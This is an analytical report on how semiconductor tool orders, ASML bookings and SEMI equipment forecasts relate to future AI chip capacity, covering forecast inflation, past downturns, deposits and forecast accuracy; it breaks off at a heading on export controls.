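Forecast inflation is one cause of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of swings in demand to grow at each step up a supply chain. Toolmakers are several steps up from the people who use chips, so their orders swing more than chip sales do. This happens even when every company forecasts honestly, because chipmakers buy tools mainly to add capacity.

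In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker has 100 tools, all in use, and replaces a tenth of them every year, so it normally orders ten a year. Then demand for its chips rises by 10% and stays at the new level. The table shows its orders under three ways of planning.

| How the chipmaker plans | Normal year | Year demand rises 10% | Next year, demand flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for current demand | 10 | 20 | 11 |
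| Expects another 10% rise | 10 | 31 | 1 |
| Expects another 10% rise and adds 25% in case of rationing | 10 | 39 | 0 |

In the first row, the chipmaker needs ten replacements and ten extra tools, so a 10% rise in chip demand doubles its orders. The next year its orders fall by 45%, although chip demand does not fall. In the second row, the chipmaker assumes that growth will continue and buys enough tools for 121% of the original demand. Its orders triple and then almost disappear. In the third row, it receives everything it asked for and ends up with more tools than it can use.

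The example also shows that a fall in tool orders during an AI boom is evidence that AI compute will grow more slowly, and that only a very deep fall suggests chipmaking capacity will shrink. If the chipmaker expands by 30% in one year, it orders 40 tools. If its expansion slows to 20% the next year, it orders 39, and if it slows to 10%, it orders 26. In the last case, orders drop by 35%, but the chipmaker can still make 10% more chips than the year before.

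Toolmakers pass the swings on to their own suppliers. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that some parts take more than three years to arrive. Such long waits give toolmakers the same reason to over-order parts that chipmakers have to over-order tools.

### What became of 3,031 orders

The best evidence on soft orders is about 25 years old. From September 1999 to July 2001, Terwiesch and colleagues tracked all the soft and firm orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 toolmakers. The chipmaker shared its forecasts two years or more ahead but usually signed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted the tool. It turned 53.2% of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest.

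The period includes the start of the 2001 crash, so some of those cancellations were for tools that chipmakers had sincerely planned to buy but no longer needed. An outsider can't distinguish a padded forecast from a mistaken one. But some cancellations came before the crash. Of the four orders the study gives as examples, the chipmaker cancelled two in March and May 2000, at the height of the boom.

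The study measures forecast volatility by adding up every change to an order's requested delivery date, whether earlier or later. If the chipmaker moves a tool's delivery from May to March and then to June, the order scores five months, two for the first change and three for the second. The average order scored 3.76 months, and the most volatile one 51.2. The study measures forecast inflation by dividing the number of soft orders the chipmaker had cancelled with a given toolmaker in the previous three months by the number of all its orders with that toolmaker.

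Toolmakers delivered later when chipmakers changed the dates of their orders. One study, which adjusted for the tool's price, type and requested delivery time, found that each month by which the chipmaker had moved an order's date added about a quarter of a month to the wait. A reputation for changing dates also lengthened the wait. When the average change across a toolmaker's recent orders rose by a month, the next tool took about 0.16 months longer.

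Cancellations had a much larger effect in upturns, which the study defined as periods when SEMI's book-to-bill ratio was above 1. In a downturn, the estimated delay rose from 7.6 days for a chipmaker that had cancelled nothing to 14.1 days for one that had cancelled 45% of its orders. In an upturn, it rose from 19.5 days to 91.2. A toolmaker with a full order book can put an unreliable customer at the back of the queue, but in a slump it needs that customer's business.

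The chipmaker retaliated in turn by cancelling more often with toolmakers that had delivered late. The study reports that one week's lateness raised the probability of cancellation by 19 percentage points, which looks too high. The estimate comes from a logit model, in which a coefficient of 0.19 is a change in the log odds. At the sample's cancellation rate of 47%, that raises the probability by about five percentage points.

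### Why toolmakers discount forecasts

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003), examined one toolmaker's side of the problem. It studied 143 soft orders that a large chipmaker had placed with one of the biggest toolmakers. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100.

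The toolmaker had to decide when to start building. In the study's phrase, it could "wait and be late or rush and be wrong". If it started early, it might have to store a finished machine or write off work on a cancelled one. If it started late, it would miss the delivery date. In simplified form, it chose the starting date that minimised

expected cost = c × (months of work before a cancellation) + h × (months finished early) + g × (months finished late)

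The toolmaker had no record of c, h and g, so the researchers assumed that it was acting rationally and estimated the values that best explained when it had finished each of the 100 tools. With the cost of delay, g, set to 1, the estimated cost of cancellation, c, was 2.1 and the estimated cost of holding a finished machine, h, was 3.0.

The toolmaker therefore treated finishing a machine a month early as three times as bad as finishing it a month late. For the two companies together, finishing late was worse, since storing a machine costs far less than idling a fab. But the toolmaker paid for the storage, while the chipmaker paid for the idle fab. The researchers concluded that the toolmaker was mostly ignoring the forecasts.

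Changing one cost at a time would have helped only a little. Tools arrived a little under 0.4 months late on average. In the researchers' simulation, doubling the cost of lateness cut the average delay by 0.15 months, and so did halving both the holding and cancellation costs. The researchers recommended that the chipmaker accept tools early and pay a fee when it cancelled. The fee would compensate the toolmaker and make the forecasts believable, because padding them would cost the chipmaker money. The chipmaker did not adopt these recommendations at first, but it started a project to give toolmakers a range of possible orders instead of a single number.

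Both studies probably describe the same chipmaker, so they are not independent evidence. In both, the buyer could demand delivery within months and cancel for free. ASML's customers in 2026 have less bargaining power because they are competing for machines that only ASML makes.

Still, the findings help explain how over-ordering can coexist with the caution Patel sees among suppliers. Chipmakers inflate their forecasts, and toolmakers discount them. A toolmaker that prepared for only half of its soft orders in 1999–2001 would have been almost exactly right, but the same discounting leaves the industry short of tools when a boom lasts.

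### Four downturns

Hutcheson (2026) counts 14 chip industry downturns since 1963, about one every 4.4 years, in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, published by the research firm TechInsights. In those downturns, chip sales fell by an average of 8% and equipment sales by 20%. The table shows how far the pattern varied across four downturns since 2000, using SEMI's annual equipment totals and the chip industry's own sales statistics.

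| Downturn | Growth in equipment sales in the two years to the peak | Equipment sales at the peak ($ billion) | Equipment sales at the low ($ billion) | Fall in equipment sales | Fall in chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | More than 100% | 48 (2000) | 20 (2002) | 58% | 32% |
| 2008–09 | 30% | 43 (2007) | 16 (2009) | 63% | 11% |
| 2019 | 57% | 64.5 (2018) | 59.8 (2019) | 7% | 12% |
| 2023 | 51% | 107.6 (2022) | 106.3 (2023) | 1% | 8% |

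Tool orders gave almost no warning of the 2001 chip downturn. Internet companies' shares began falling in March 2000, and demand for PCs and telecoms equipment weakened later that year, but SEMI's book-to-bill ratio stayed above 1 for nearly all of 2000. By the time the ratio collapsed in early 2001, chip sales were already falling. A forecaster relying on orders in mid-2000 would have predicted another year of rapid growth.

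Orders were a better indicator in 2008. Memory makers had expanded heavily in the two years before, and DRAM prices collapsed during 2007. By April 2008, Japanese toolmakers' orders were down 35% on the year, five months before the failure of Lehman Brothers turned a financial crisis into a worldwide slump. The orders correctly indicated a downturn in equipment but could not indicate its depth, because the slump then cut demand for chips of every kind. Equipment sales recovered just as abruptly, rising from $16 billion in 2009 to about $40 billion in 2010, so anyone who had extrapolated from the orders of early 2009 would have been wrong by a factor of more than two.

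The downturn of 2019 came after SEMI had stopped publishing its order figures, leaving only sales figures. SEMI's *Global Growth Slows in Fourth Quarter*, by the analyst Walt Custer, records how suddenly growth slowed. In the third quarter of 2018, equipment shipments were 10.6% higher than a year before and chip shipments 15.2% higher. In the fourth quarter, equipment was down 1.6% and chips were up only 0.6%. In December alone, both were down about 9%. Equipment sales therefore did not lead chip sales. Custer recommended two other indicators, both of which pointed to further decline: surveys of purchasing managers, and the combined sales of 14 Taiwanese chipmakers, which come out about ten days after each month ends.

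### The shortage orders of 2021 and 2022

The downturn of 2023 followed the pandemic chip shortage, when buyers of all kinds ordered more chips than they needed, hoping to get enough. Chipmakers responded by ordering tools. Equipment sales rose 44% in 2021, to $103 billion, and ASML's bookings reached €30.7 billion in 2022, twice its system sales that year.

Demand for PCs and phones began to fall first, in the first half of 2022, while ASML's orders were still rising. Memory prices fell next, and then memory makers cut their spending. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would reduce its investment by more than half in 2023. That same month, TSMC lowered its 2022 capex plan from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. It attributed roughly half of the cut to a weaker outlook and the other half to tools arriving late.

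ASML's bookings then fell 35% in 2023, to €20.0 billion, and slipped again in 2024. But customers cancelled few of their earlier orders. ASML's sales rose 30% in 2023 because it was still delivering machines ordered during the shortage. Chinese chipmakers also took many machines that others had postponed, partly to stockpile them ahead of trade rules. Worldwide equipment sales therefore barely fell.

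Equipment orders were a misleading indicator of AI demand in both 2022 and 2023. They were high in 2022 because of phones, PCs and cars, then fell in 2023 while sales of AI compute grew about sixfold. TSMC had built its 5-nanometre lines mainly for phone and PC processors, but in 2023 they had spare capacity available for AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which used a version of that process. Over-ordering makes tool orders a worse forecast of the next year's demand, but chipmakers can later use the tools they install to make other chips.

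This is truer of processors than of memory. The memory makers' cuts in 2022 and 2023 are one reason they had so little clean-room space when the HBM shortage began in 2025. A bust can therefore affect AI compute two or three years later.

### Overspending or bad timing

Many people in the industry believe that chipmakers cause their own busts. In good years they buy too many tools, the new capacity opens all at once, chip prices fall and they all stop buying tools.

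Hutcheson disputes that overspending causes downturns. He finds that excess spending before a downturn correlates poorly with the downturn's severity. He attributes the damage to unexpected swings in demand combined with the long lag between spending and output, and says the trigger is always on the demand side. He thinks people blame overspending because they remember the cases that fit.

The four downturns above are too few to settle the question, but they favour Hutcheson's view. Spending rose least before 2008, yet the fall that followed was the deepest. Equipment sales grew by more than half before both 2019 and 2023, and the falls that followed were mild. Only 2001 fits the common view. However, growth in spending is a crude measure of excess, since a chipmaker overspends only if its capacity grows faster than demand. The memory glut of 2007 probably did reflect overspending in that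 sense, and it explains why toolmakers' orders fell before the financial crisis.

A lag can produce a glut even if nobody spends recklessly. Suppose demand is 100 units and has been growing by 20% a year. A chipmaker whose fabs take two years to build plans capacity of 144 units for the second year. If growth slows to 5% as soon as it has committed the money, demand in that year is only 110 units, and the chipmaker has 31% too much capacity. If it had made the same forecast but fabs took one year to build, it would have built capacity for 120 units, noticed the slowdown and stopped expanding, leaving an excess of 9% in the second year.

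Equipment makers are especially exposed because their sales depend on what Hutcheson calls the "second derivative" of the economy, meaning whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. He reports that this measure weakened for world output before all 14 downturns. It is less useful for forecasting than that record suggests, because world growth slows often and the measure must also have weakened many times when no downturn followed.

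If Hutcheson is right, tool orders cannot warn of a bust, because chip buyers cause it. They can still show how much damage a fall in demand would do. With a backlog of a year and a half and plans that reach two or three years ahead, chipmakers would receive many tools after the demand that justified them had gone. In that respect, the industry is more exposed in 2026 than when a chipmaker could order a tool three months before delivery.

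He also warns against assuming that the mild downturns since 2010 reflect a permanent change in the industry. AI demand is one reason to take the warning seriously. Its growth offset some of the weakness in phones and PCs in 2023, but phone and PC makers could hardly make up for a fall in AI demand, especially in HBM, where AI chips take nearly all the supply.

### Tools for 2029 and 2030

The current boom is large by any of these standards. Equipment sales reached $36.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a record for a first quarter (Li, 2026, *AI chip race lifts semiconductor equipment sales to record US$36.55bn*). Third-quarter sales were a third higher than that.

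It also began abruptly. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. Three months later its quarterly bookings had more than doubled, and Fouquet said customers had become more confident that AI demand would last, according to RTÉ. By October 2026 ASML was forecasting sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, at least 35% more than in 2025. A change of outlook can produce a jump this large even when customers don't pad their orders, as the second row of the bullwhip example shows, and it can reverse just as quickly.

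Requests for machines in 2029 and 2030 are the weakest evidence of future compute. MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026) reports that Fouquet described the order intake for 2028 as large and spoke of "strong interest" in placing orders for the following two years. Pavan Daswani, an analyst at Citigroup, thought this interest more important than whether ASML could make closer to 90 EUV tools in 2027. For estimating AI compute, 2027 output matters more because it is tied to orders that customers have already signed. A request for 2030 costs the customer nothing and reaches further ahead than the forecasts of 1999–2001, almost half of which came to nothing.

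The timing is also suspicious. On 10 November, less than a month after ASML warned of a shortage, Eastmoney's *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机 以支撑先进DRAM扩产 单家投资上限接近千亿* (2026), citing Korean media, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were competing to order EUV tools and secure delivery dates. Each might spend up to 20 trillion won, roughly $14 billion. At $300 million to $400 million a tool, that would buy each company 35 to 47 machines. Together they would take most or all of ASML's planned output for 2027, leaving little for TSMC. The spending may be spread over several years, and both companies do need more EUV tools for advanced DRAM. But buyers have most reason to exaggerate their needs when a supplier has publicly warned of a shortage and customers are rushing for places in the queue.

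One way to test such requests is to check whether the chipmaker will have a clean room for the machines by the delivery date. Another is to look at purchases that don't improve a chipmaker's place in the queue. A chipmaker that upgrades an EUV machine it already owns gets more wafers within months but no claim on future machines, so it has no reason to buy upgrades it doesn't need. Evertiq reported that ASML's service and upgrade sales reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than ASML had forecast, because demand for these upgrades was strong. This is good evidence that the shortage of capacity in 2026 is real, but it doesn't show whether capacity will still be short in 2029.

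### Deposits and binding contracts

Suppliers in the AI chip supply chain are asking for more deposits, which make orders firmer. The clearest example is in tools for making substrates, the small circuit boards on which packaged chips sit. Some of these tools take about 30 months to arrive. Substrate makers are signing letters of intent and paying in advance to reserve them before placing formal orders, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Stretches FC-BGA Equipment Lead Times to 30 Months* (2026). A letter of intent alone is little better than a soft order, but the advance payment is similar to the cancellation fee that Cohen and colleagues recommended.

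How much padding a deposit prevents depends on its size. Suppose a chipmaker must put down 10% on a $350 million EUV tool and loses the $35 million if it cancels. Suppose also that having the tool when it needs it would avoid a one-month delay to a fab, worth $72 million at the old estimate of $100,000 an hour. If p is the chance that it will need the tool, reserving one is worthwhile when

p × 72 > (1 − p) × 35

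which holds whenever p is above about 33%. The chipmaker would still reserve tools that it would probably never use. The deposit stops only the most speculative requests, and at today's fab costs it would stop even fewer.

A deposit does even less to deter cancellation once demand has collapsed. A chipmaker that cancels loses its $35 million deposit but avoids paying the remaining $315 million for a machine it doesn't need. Deposits therefore do more to discourage excess orders in a boom than to prevent cancellations in a bust.

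Contracts that the buyer cannot cancel give suppliers more protection because the buyer owes the full price, but a supplier that wants future business often renegotiates. During the last shortage, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries signed long-term supply agreements with many customers. When demand fell in 2023, it let some of them take fewer wafers in return for compensation, so the contracts protected its income better than its output. A forecaster of AI compute cares about output, and if both sides agree to postpone a tool by a year, it adds no capacity during that year.

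A binding contract also depends on the buyer's ability to pay. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that TSMC has begun setting a credit limit for each customer and requiring cash for orders above it, and that some customers may have to prepay to keep their share of capacity. The reports come from unnamed industry sources, and TSMC has not confirmed them. If they are right, the rules most affect designers of custom AI chips, several of which depend on raising money from investors. The policy would remove some weak orders before they led TSMC to buy tools, but it would also suggest that TSMC sees a real chance of customers failing to pay.

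### Who pays for the machines

When an AI chip buyer pays for its supplier's tools, it sends a stronger signal than when it pays a deposit, because it has put its own money into capacity that would be worth little to it if demand fell. Epoch AI mentions reports of such offers to SK Hynix, and Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), a newsletter, mentions reports that Nvidia and Tesla are funding substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. None of these is well documented. If the reports are accurate, the substrate maker also no longer has to guess whether Nvidia, which knows more about demand for AI chips, has padded its forecast.

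Financing that flows from chipmakers to their customers should worry forecasters more. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes industry discussion of Samsung and SK Hynix giving financial support to their AI customers. This would protect their chip orders but expose them to losses if the customers' investments failed. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel similarly lent customers money to buy their products, and sales looked strong until the customers went bankrupt. Tool orders give little independent information about demand when the chipmaker placing them has partly created that demand by financing its customers.

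Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, said on 23 November that customers had not changed their orders for AI chips, Faisal reported. That rules out a collapse already under way, but it is weak evidence that orders will hold up in 2027. In both 2000 and the first half of 2022, tool orders were still strong after weakness had begun in the markets that later pulled them down.

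## How accurate equipment-based forecasts have been

Economists have tested whether tool orders and other early signs predict chip sales, and SEMI has published equipment forecasts that readers can compare with actual results. Neither the studies nor SEMI's forecasts show how well equipment orders predict AI compute. The studies predict total chip sales, chipmakers' investment or the area of silicon fabs use, and AI chips were a small part of all three for most of the years studied.

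### Testing orders against chip sales

The standard test asks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Economists call this Granger causality, although it shows only that one series helps to predict the other, not that it causes it. To test tool orders, a researcher fits two equations to the same data. The first predicts chip sales, S, from their own past, and the second adds past tool orders, O:

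S(t) = a + b₁·S(t−1) + … + b_p·S(t−p) + error

S(t) = a + b₁·S(t−1) + … + b_p·S(t−p) + c₁·O(t−1) + … + c_q·O(t−q) + error

If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the squared errors of the two equations, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the second equation, the test statistic is

F = [(R₁ − R₂) ÷ q] ÷ [R₂ ÷ (n − k)]

A large F means adding orders reduced the errors by more than chance would explain. An indicator can pass this test and still be of little use. Suppose a researcher has 156 months of data and uses four past values of each series, so that k is 9. If adding orders cuts the squared errors from 100 to 90, F is (10 ÷ 4) ÷ (90 ÷ 147), or 4.1. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time, yet the typical forecast error would shrink by only 5%.

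In *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators*, Chow and Choy (2006) used Granger tests to examine indicators of expectations, orders, inventories and prices. They combined the indicators with world chip sales in a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from the past values of all of them. Their simulations of how chip sales respond to a change in each indicator confirmed that the selected indicators lead sales.

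A vector autoregression (VAR) with five series and six past values of each has 31 coefficients in every equation, and a model that flexible tends to fit noise in the data. A Bayesian VAR reduces this problem by starting from the assumption that most coefficients are close to zero. Chow and Choy's Bayesian VAR gave better forecasts than three other models in periods outside the data used to fit it. One of those models used only past chip sales, and another used a single index built from the indicators. The Bayesian VAR also predicted the turning points of the technology boom and bust around 2000.

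This success is weak evidence about tool orders, because the model apparently did not include them. *Human vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2025) lists the model's four indicators as the Nasdaq share index, new orders, the US ratio of shipments to inventories, and producer prices, and it lists equipment orders separately, under other studies. An earlier draft of the model's paper, with the same main title (Choy and Chow, 2004), also included a measure of investment, and its VAR did only about as well as the single index. Share prices may have been the more useful warning, since they fell months before tool orders did.

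*Semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2014) compared a wide range of models for forecasting chip sales, using data from 1991 to 2010. The indicators included North American toolmakers' bookings, inventories and an index of chip companies' shares. Bayesian models forecast better than ordinary vector autoregressions and better than models that used only past sales. This is encouraging for indicators in general, but the study ranked models, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from tool bookings.

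Bookings may also follow chip sales instead of leading them. An earlier paper, *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2013), found that short-run relationships between chip sales and variables such as equipment orders often run in both directions. Strong chip sales lead chipmakers to order tools, so a rise in orders can reflect demand already visible in sales as well as indicate future supply.

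Fab utilisation may give earlier notice of a change in chip sales. Tan (2011), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, found that capacity utilisation changes before chip sales, which change before chip prices. This fits how chipmakers respond to demand, since they can run existing tools harder within weeks, but new tools take a year or more to add output.

The most direct evidence on the book-to-bill ratio is 東's *半導体企業における設備投資に関する実証研究*, an empirical study of chipmakers' investment. It compared several versions of the ratio with Japanese chipmakers' capex from 1987 to 2014. SEMI's version had a correlation of only 0.15 with capex in the same year, but 0.53 with capex a year later, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation in the next year's capex (0.53 squared). Part of that correlation is automatic, because chipmakers pay for many tools the year after they order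 them.

東 also compared the ratio with Japan's production of electronic parts and devices and found a much less stable relationship. For SEMI's ratio, the correlation was 0.51 from 1998 to 2002, −0.23 from 2002 to 2008 and 0.51 again from 2008 to 2015. The negative correlation is not statistically significant, but the −0.30 correlation for a similar Japanese ratio is. The industry moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, in those years. 東 suggests that the costs of the move and the resulting mergers among Japanese chipmakers disrupted the usual relationship. A model fitted to the years before 2002 would have predicted a rise in output when a fall was more likely.

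### Experts, past sales and the economy

The main public forecasts of chip sales come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body whose members meet every May and November to agree on them. Members know their own customers' orders, contracts and projects. Steinmeister and Pauly, statisticians at TU Dortmund University, tested whether this knowledge makes the forecasts more accurate than those from models that use only past sales. They compared forecasts for 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023.

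The experts did better when the models had no data from the quarter they were predicting. The best model's average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 33% higher than the experts'. Its percentage error was 9% higher.

The result reversed once the models also had sales for the first month of the quarter. The models' lowest squared error was then 36% below the experts', and their lowest percentage error was 39% below. Knowing one month in three should by itself cut squared errors by about a third, so the comparison is fair only if the experts also knew that month's sales. Steinmeister and Pauly argue that the experts probably did, because they meet around the middle of the quarter and WSTS publishes the first month's figures together with the forecast.

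Knowing customers' orders gave the experts a small advantage, but one month of sales data outweighed it. This is only weak evidence against tool orders as a leading indicator, because the study tested forecasts only one quarter ahead.

Forecasts of silicon area have been accurate over longer periods without relying mainly on orders. *The ESF Model* (Meldrum, 2018) reports on 23 quarterly forecasts of the wafer area that suppliers ship to chipmakers. The model relies on forecasts of global consumption and investment, adjusted for PCs, smartphones, inventories and fab capacity. Book-to-bill figures were only one of several checks on the result.

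Meldrum's forecasts had a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, whether high or low) of 2.4% one quarter ahead and 2.6% eight quarters ahead. These errors are very low for an industry where wafer shipments once fell 36% in a quarter. But they are errors in cumulative totals, so a forecast that was too high in one quarter could offset one that was too low in another. The forecasts also date from 2012 to 2018, a period without a deep downturn, and Meldrum sold them to clients.

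Wafer area swings much less than equipment sales, so it is easier to forecast. Meldrum puts its trend growth at 5.8% a year. But AI chips use so little of the total area that even an accurate forecast of it could miss the AI boom entirely.

### SEMI's forecasts against the outcomes

SEMI forecasts worldwide equipment sales every July and December. The headlines in SEMI's *Equipment Related Articles* and the opening paragraphs of some releases contain enough dollar figures to score the forecasts for 2021 and later. For 2019 and 2020, the headlines give only the direction.

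| Issued | Year forecast | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 2021 | 70 | 102.6 | −32% |
| July 2021 | 2022 | 100 | 107.6 | −7% |
| July 2022 | 2022 | 117.5 | 107.6 | +9% |
| July 2022 | 2023 | 120.8 | 106.3 | +14% |
| December 2022 | 2022 | 108.5 | 107.6 | +1% |
| December 2022 | 2023 | 91.2 | 106.3 | −14% |
| July 2023 | 2023 | 87.4 | 106.3 | −18% |
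| December 2023 | 2023 | 100 | 106.3 | −6% |
| December 2023 | 2025 | 124 | 135 | −8% |
| July 2024 | 2024 | 109 | 117 | −7% |
| December 2024 | 2026 | 139 | Not yet known | |
| July 2025 | 2025 | 125.5 | 135 | −7% |
| December 2025 | 2027 | 156 | Not yet known | |
| July 2026 | 2026 | 165.9 | Not yet known | |
| July 2026 | 2028 | About 229 | Not yet known | |

Forecasts of 2023 equipment sales became less accurate until the last month of the year. In July 2022, SEMI (2022) expected sales to grow to $120.8 billion. In December 2022, SEMI (2022) expected them to fall to $91.2 billion, and in July 2023, SEMI (2023) lowered the forecast to $87.4 billion. SEMI (2023) raised it to $100 billion in December 2023, and actual sales for the year were $106.3 billion.

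The July 2023 forecast of an 18.6% fall in full-year sales is the hardest to excuse. SEMI had reported in June that first-quarter sales were up 9% from a year earlier, so sales over the remaining three quarters would have had to fall by more than 25% for the forecast to be right. They fell by only 2% in the second quarter and 11% in the third.

A forecast is useful only if it beats methods that require no knowledge of the industry. The next table compares SEMI's mean absolute error with those of two such methods. The no-change method repeats the latest full-year total, and the trend method extends the average growth rate of the previous five years. For December forecasts of later years, both methods start from SEMI's estimate for the year about to end.

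| Forecast | Number scored | SEMI | No change | Five-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, for the same year | 2 | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| July, for the same year | 4 | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| July or December, for the next year | 4 | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| December, for two years ahead | 1 | 8% | 26% | 12% |

SEMI's July forecasts for the same year were worse than either simple method, but this result depends on 2023. Without that year, SEMI's average error is 8% and the no-change method's is 9%. If the sample includes SEMI's July forecasts for 2017 and 2018, which were 13% and 3% too low, its average error over all six years is 9%, compared with 11% for the no-change method.

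SEMI's forecasts of the next year's sales were more accurate than those of both methods. Much of its lead over the no-change method comes from 2021 and 2022, when that method repeated totals from before a 44% jump in sales. SEMI also missed most of that jump, since its $70 billion forecast for 2021 was lower than 2020 sales turned out to be.

Only one SEMI forecast can be used to check its accuracy two years ahead, the horizon that matters most for AI compute. That forecast was 8% too low, a good result given that SEMI made it in December 2023, when few people expected AI to drive so much investment. But one success cannot show how reliable such forecasts are. SEMI's forecasts for the next year have been wrong by an average of 17%. If its forecast of about $229 billion for 2028 is too high or too low by that much, actual sales will be about $196 billion or $276 billion. The uncertainty is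 probably wider, because SEMI made the forecast almost two and a half years before the end of 2028.

### Misses in the current boom

In December 2024, SEMI forecast equipment sales of $139 billion for 2026, 16% below its July 2026 forecast of $165.9 billion. Even the July forecast now looks low. SEMI's quarterly figures and growth rates imply sales of about $125 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so sales would have to fall by about a sixth in the fourth quarter to match the forecast. If they stay at the third-quarter level, the forecast will be about 5% too low.

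ASML's January forecast of 2026 sales, €34 billion to €39 billion, missed by more. By October ASML had raised the range to €44 billion to €45 billion. The midpoint of the January range was 18% below the midpoint of the October range. ASML is also about to reach the bottom of its forecast range for 2030, €44 billion to €60 billion, four years early.

ASML's bookings would have been a better guide in this case. They grew by 48% in 2025, and a forecaster who assumed that total sales would grow by the same percentage in 2026 would have predicted €48 billion, about 9% too high. But the same rule would have failed a year earlier. Bookings fell by about 6% in 2024, which would have implied machine sales of €20.6 billion in 2025. That forecast would have been 16% too low, because ASML drew on its backlog.

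Forecasts for 2027 have risen just as fast. Lam Research and KLA now expect WFE spending of more than $200 billion that year. That is at least 48% above SEMI's December 2025 forecast and at least 14% above the roughly $175 billion that SEMI's July figures implied.

Some of that increase comes from a difference in definition. Each company makes its own estimate of WFE, and estimates can differ over whether to include spare parts, upgrades, some packaging tools or sales by small Chinese toolmakers. Lam's figure for 2026, in the mid-$150 billions, is about 8% higher than SEMI's $143.9 billion, although Lam's is three months newer. If the whole 8% were due to definitions, Lam's $200 billion for 2027 would be equivalent to about $186 billion on SEMI's basis, and would exceed SEMI's July estimate by about $11 billion instead of $25 billion.

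Growth rates are safer to compare because each source uses the same definition for both years. SEMI's July figures imply that WFE spending will grow about 22% in 2027, and Lam's imply at least 29%.

Mixing up categories can also make a bad forecast look good. SEMI's $139 billion for 2026 covered all equipment, including test and packaging. Someone who compared it with the latest WFE figure, $143.9 billion, would conclude that SEMI had been only 3% too low, but the correct comparison puts the shortfall at 16%.

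### Which way the errors lean

Eight of the 11 scored forecasts were too low, and the average error was −7%. Of six older forecasts from SEMI's headlines, issued between December 2015 and December 2018, five were also too low, by 1% to 13%, and one was 1% too high.

These errors are not independent, since four of the 11 forecasts are for 2023. The period was also unusually good for toolmakers. Equipment sales almost quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, and cautious forecasts are usually too low when sales grow that fast. If sales had stagnated, the same forecasting habits might have produced errors in both directions.

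The three forecasts that were too high all date from 2022. SEMI made two of them in July, near the end of the shortage. During the memory slump that followed, it made two forecasts for 2023 that were far too low. These errors seem to come more from assuming that current conditions will last than from constant caution. The forecasts since then have been too low because the boom has kept accelerating.

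A forecaster should therefore be careful about correcting for the bias. Adding 7% to SEMI's July forecasts would have made those for 2024 and 2025 almost exact, but it would also have raised the error in the July 2022 forecast for that year, made just before growth stopped, from 9% to 17%.

Companies have a reason to forecast low, because investors usually punish a missed sales forecast more than they reward a higher target at the start of the year. ASML's January range probably reflected this as well as uncertainty about how quickly it could build machines. The bias could weaken or reverse for forecasts of the whole market several years ahead, such as Lam's, because investors cannot hold Lam responsible for total spending, and a growing market makes its shares more attractive.

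### Wrong level or wrong direction

Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a forecast got the direction of change right. SEMI's July and December 2022 forecasts for 2023 were both wrong by about 14%, but the July forecast predicted growth, while the December forecast correctly predicted a fall and overestimated its size, at 16% instead of 1%. The December forecast was therefore more useful for judging whether the industry would keep expanding. The no-change method came closer to the actual total than either forecast, although it can never predict a turning point.

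SEMI has predicted the direction of changes in equipment sales better than their size. Sales fell in only two years between 2019 and 2025, and SEMI predicted both declines the December before. In December 2018 it also correctly forecast a new sales record in 2020, but a year later it wrongly moved the expected record to 2021.

SEMI did not predict either fall much earlier than that. In June 2018, in a separate forecast of fab spending, it expected records in 2018 and 2019. Quarterly equipment sales were already slipping, from $17.0 billion in the first quarter to $16.7 billion in the second and $15.8 billion in the third, so by December SEMI was partly describing a decline that had begun. Its December 2022 warning was more impressive, because third-quarter sales had still been 9% higher than a year before.

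Aubry and Renou-Maissant found that Markov-switching models gave valuable forecasts of turning points. These models assume that the industry is always in one of a few states, such as expansion or contraction, and estimate the probability that it will move from one to another, so they produce a probability of a downturn instead of a single sales figure.

Past cycles give a rough starting point for estimating the chance that an upturn in chip sales will end within a year. Tan and Mathews (2007), in *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries*, dated the turning points in chip sales from 1977 to 2004, measured against their long-run trend. They report an average upturn of 13 quarters, but their chronology swaps the length and size of one upturn. Correcting this lowers the average to 10 quarters. If an upturn were equally likely to end in any quarter, it would have a 10% chance of ending each quarter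 and a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending within a year.

The real chance varies with conditions, and upturns lasted from six to 13 quarters. The estimate is still a useful check on forecasts such as SEMI's for 2028, which show sales rising every year. By this estimate, an upturn has only about a 43% chance of lasting another two years.

Tan and Mathews also found that the wider economy and chipmaking capacity were among the most important causes of the cycle. They left capital spending out of the detailed analysis because they had only annual figures. Annual data would give fewer than 30 observations for the whole period and can miss a turning point that comes and goes within a year. Anyone repeating such tests on tool orders now has the same problem, because SEMI and ASML have stopped publishing regular bookings figures.

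SEMI's scored forecasts don't include a deep downturn, so their average error understates how far off a forecast could be if it missed one. A no-change forecast made at the peak in 2000 would have been 140% too high two years later, more than four times SEMI's worst error since 2020.

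## How export controls distort the signal

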